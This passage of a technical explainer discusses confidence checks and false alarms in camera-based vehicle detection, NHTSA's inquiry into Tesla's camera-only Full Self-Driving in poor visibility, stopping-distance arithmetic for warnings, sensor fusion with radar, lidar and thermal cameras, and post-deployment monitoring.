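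The system also needs a confidence threshold, because a sharp, well-lit picture of an overturned van passes any image check even if the model has never trained on that pose. A noisy picture may fail the check but still show an obvious bus. To set the check's limits, the team can plot the model's accuracy on labelled pictures against each measurement.

False alarms limit how sensitive the check can be. At 30 pictures a second, a check that wrongly flags 1% of good pictures raises 18 false alarms a minute. Waiting for 15 flagged pictures in a row would remove most of these, but would also delay every real alarm by half a second.

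### The inquiry into Tesla's camera-only system

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how well Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) detects when visibility is too poor for its cameras. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to supervise. NHTSA opened the inquiry, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

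On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to Electrek (2026), this is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists about 3.2 million vehicles, nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents to analyse. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

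Tesla started developing an update to its detection of poor visibility on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them.

According to the NHTSA document closing the first phase, Tesla also said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Working from raw sensor counts could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it can't recover differences between pixels that glare has saturated. Tesla gave the agency a presentation on the method in July 2025 and asked it to keep the marked information confidential.

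NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, contains 24 requests. The agency asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver, and how many correct and false detections it makes. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Finally, it requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone.

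Tesla originally had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on photon counting, the radar document and the individual crashes. On 5 December, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, described the inquiry as still open.

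According to the same article, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that relying on cameras alone is less dangerous than combining several kinds of sensor, because conflicting data create ambiguity. Tesla also tried its own high-precision radar in some cars but dropped it, saying that it lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio. But 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) reports that Musk privately accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no satisfactory radar was available.

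None of this proves that the lack of radar caused a crash. NHTSA alleges that the system fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, and a camera-only system could in principle do both. The agency also selected the crashes because visibility was poor, so they can't be used to estimate how much glare or fog raises the crash rate. That estimate would require records of the distance driven in such conditions, with and without FSD. The drivers' role is also unclear, since NHTSA says they may not have known that they needed to intervene. Tesla can replay camera recordings through newer software to see whether an alert would have come earlier, but it can't tell from those recordings alone what a radar would have detected.

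### How early a warning has to come

A car travelling at speed v, whose driver takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate a, stops within

v × t + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², needs about 109 metres to stop, 45 before braking begins and 64 during braking. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 3.6 seconds, so the warning has to come at least that long before the car would reach a stationary obstacle.

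| Situation | Stopping distance (metres) | Warning needed (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s, dry road, attentive driver | 109 | 3.6 |
| Same, but the driver takes 3 seconds to react | 154 | 5.1 |
| Same as the first, but braking at only 4 m/s² | 158 | 5.3 |
| 20 m/s, dry road, attentive driver | 59 | 2.9 |

A late warning helps very little. If it comes two seconds before a car travelling at 30 m/s would reach an obstacle, the car covers 45 metres while the driver reacts. That leaves 15 metres for braking, so the car still hits the obstacle at about 26 m/s. The half-second delay that reduces false alarms uses up another 15 metres. A less noticeable alert could lengthen the reaction time, which is a reason to test any change to its colour or sound with drivers.

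Slowing down early makes the handover easier. If fog limits the view to 60 metres, the formula gives a maximum speed of about 20 m/s for an attentive driver on a dry road. A system that detects fog can slow to that speed without waiting for the driver. 试驾备忘录 reports that Tesla's November 2026 software adjusted speed control for bad weather, but gives no measured effect on crashes.

Glare can appear within a fraction of a second, such as at the end of a tunnel, so checking the current image can't give 3.6 seconds' warning in these cases. The system could predict some of them from a map and the sun's position. To test the handover, the team can shine a lamp into the lens on a closed track and measure the time until the alert, then the time until the driver takes control.

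### Radar, lidar and thermal cameras

Another sensor helps most if it works in conditions where the camera fails. Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, and lidar does the same with laser light. A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off.

| Sensor | Darkness | Sun glare | Fog and dust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Works | Works | Mostly works | Coarse detail, and stray echoes from metal objects |
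| Lidar | Works | Usually works, with more noise | Range falls as droplets and dust scatter the light | Cannot read colours or lit signals |
| Thermal camera | Works | Usually works | Often better than an ordinary camera in smoke or haze, but weak in dense fog | Low contrast when people and surroundings are equally warm |

A second ordinary camera is useful against occlusion, as in Ernst and colleagues' tests, but in fog both cameras would lose contrast together.

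NHTSA's July request lists useful measurements to make before buying a sensor: how far away it can detect an object, how far away it can classify one, and how accurately it measures relative speed, each in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. According to 试驾备忘录, lidar now costs on the order of a thousand yuan, and carmakers fit it to cars in the 100,000-yuan class.

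Combining sensors, or fusion, trades missed objects against false alarms. Suppose that in fog a camera misses 20% of vehicles and has a 1% false-alarm rate, a radar misses 10% and has a 2% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent. A car that brakes when either sensor detects something misses 2% of vehicles, but its false-alarm rate rises to about 3%. If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms almost disappear, but it misses 28% of vehicles. Errors are often not independent, because mud or snow can cover both sensors at once.

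Musk's worry about conflicting sensors is justified if the system gives them the wrong weights. A common rule weights each estimate by 1/σ², where σ is its expected error. Suppose the camera estimate places a car 80 metres ahead and the radar estimate places it at 50, with an expected error of 5 metres for each. The combined estimate is 65 metres. If fog has increased the camera's error to 30 metres, the correct weights give 51 metres. Fusion, like abstention, therefore needs a measure of confidence that falls when the camera's view is poor.

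Alignment also matters, because a camera and a lidar that point one degree apart disagree by about 0.9 metres on the position of an object 50 metres away. A fusion network can also learn to depend on the camera if both sensors worked well throughout training. Developers can discourage this by blanking out one sensor at random during training. They should then test the system in real fog with each sensor switched off in turn, because only that comparison shows how much the extra sensor contributes.

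### Monitoring and retesting

After deployment, the team should record the image measurements, how often the system abstains, the mix of predicted classes and, if there are several sensors, how often their results differ. If the system normally classifies 70% of the roadside camera's daytime pictures and this falls to 50%, the team should inspect the lens.

These records need no labels, but they don't reveal confident errors like those under heavy cloud in the satellite test. The team therefore also has to label a random sample that includes confident answers. Labelling 100 independent pictures a week gives 400 in four weeks, enough for a margin of error of about four percentage points. The team needs separate samples for day and night, and far more pictures to measure failures that must almost never happen.

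Missing data can hide the worst cases. Senator Markey's office noted in a letter that Tesla's automated reporting receives no data when a crash disables a car's communications. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have caused crashes to be under-reported. A monitoring system should treat an unexpected loss of contact as a possible incident and send somebody to investigate.

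The team should retest before the first winter at a new site and whenever it moves or replaces a camera, changes the exposure software, updates the model or adds a class of vehicle. The retest has to cover the image check, the thresholds and the handover as well as the model's accuracy. For example, new image processing can change how bright a foggy picture looks, so a threshold set on the old pictures may no longer trigger an alert.
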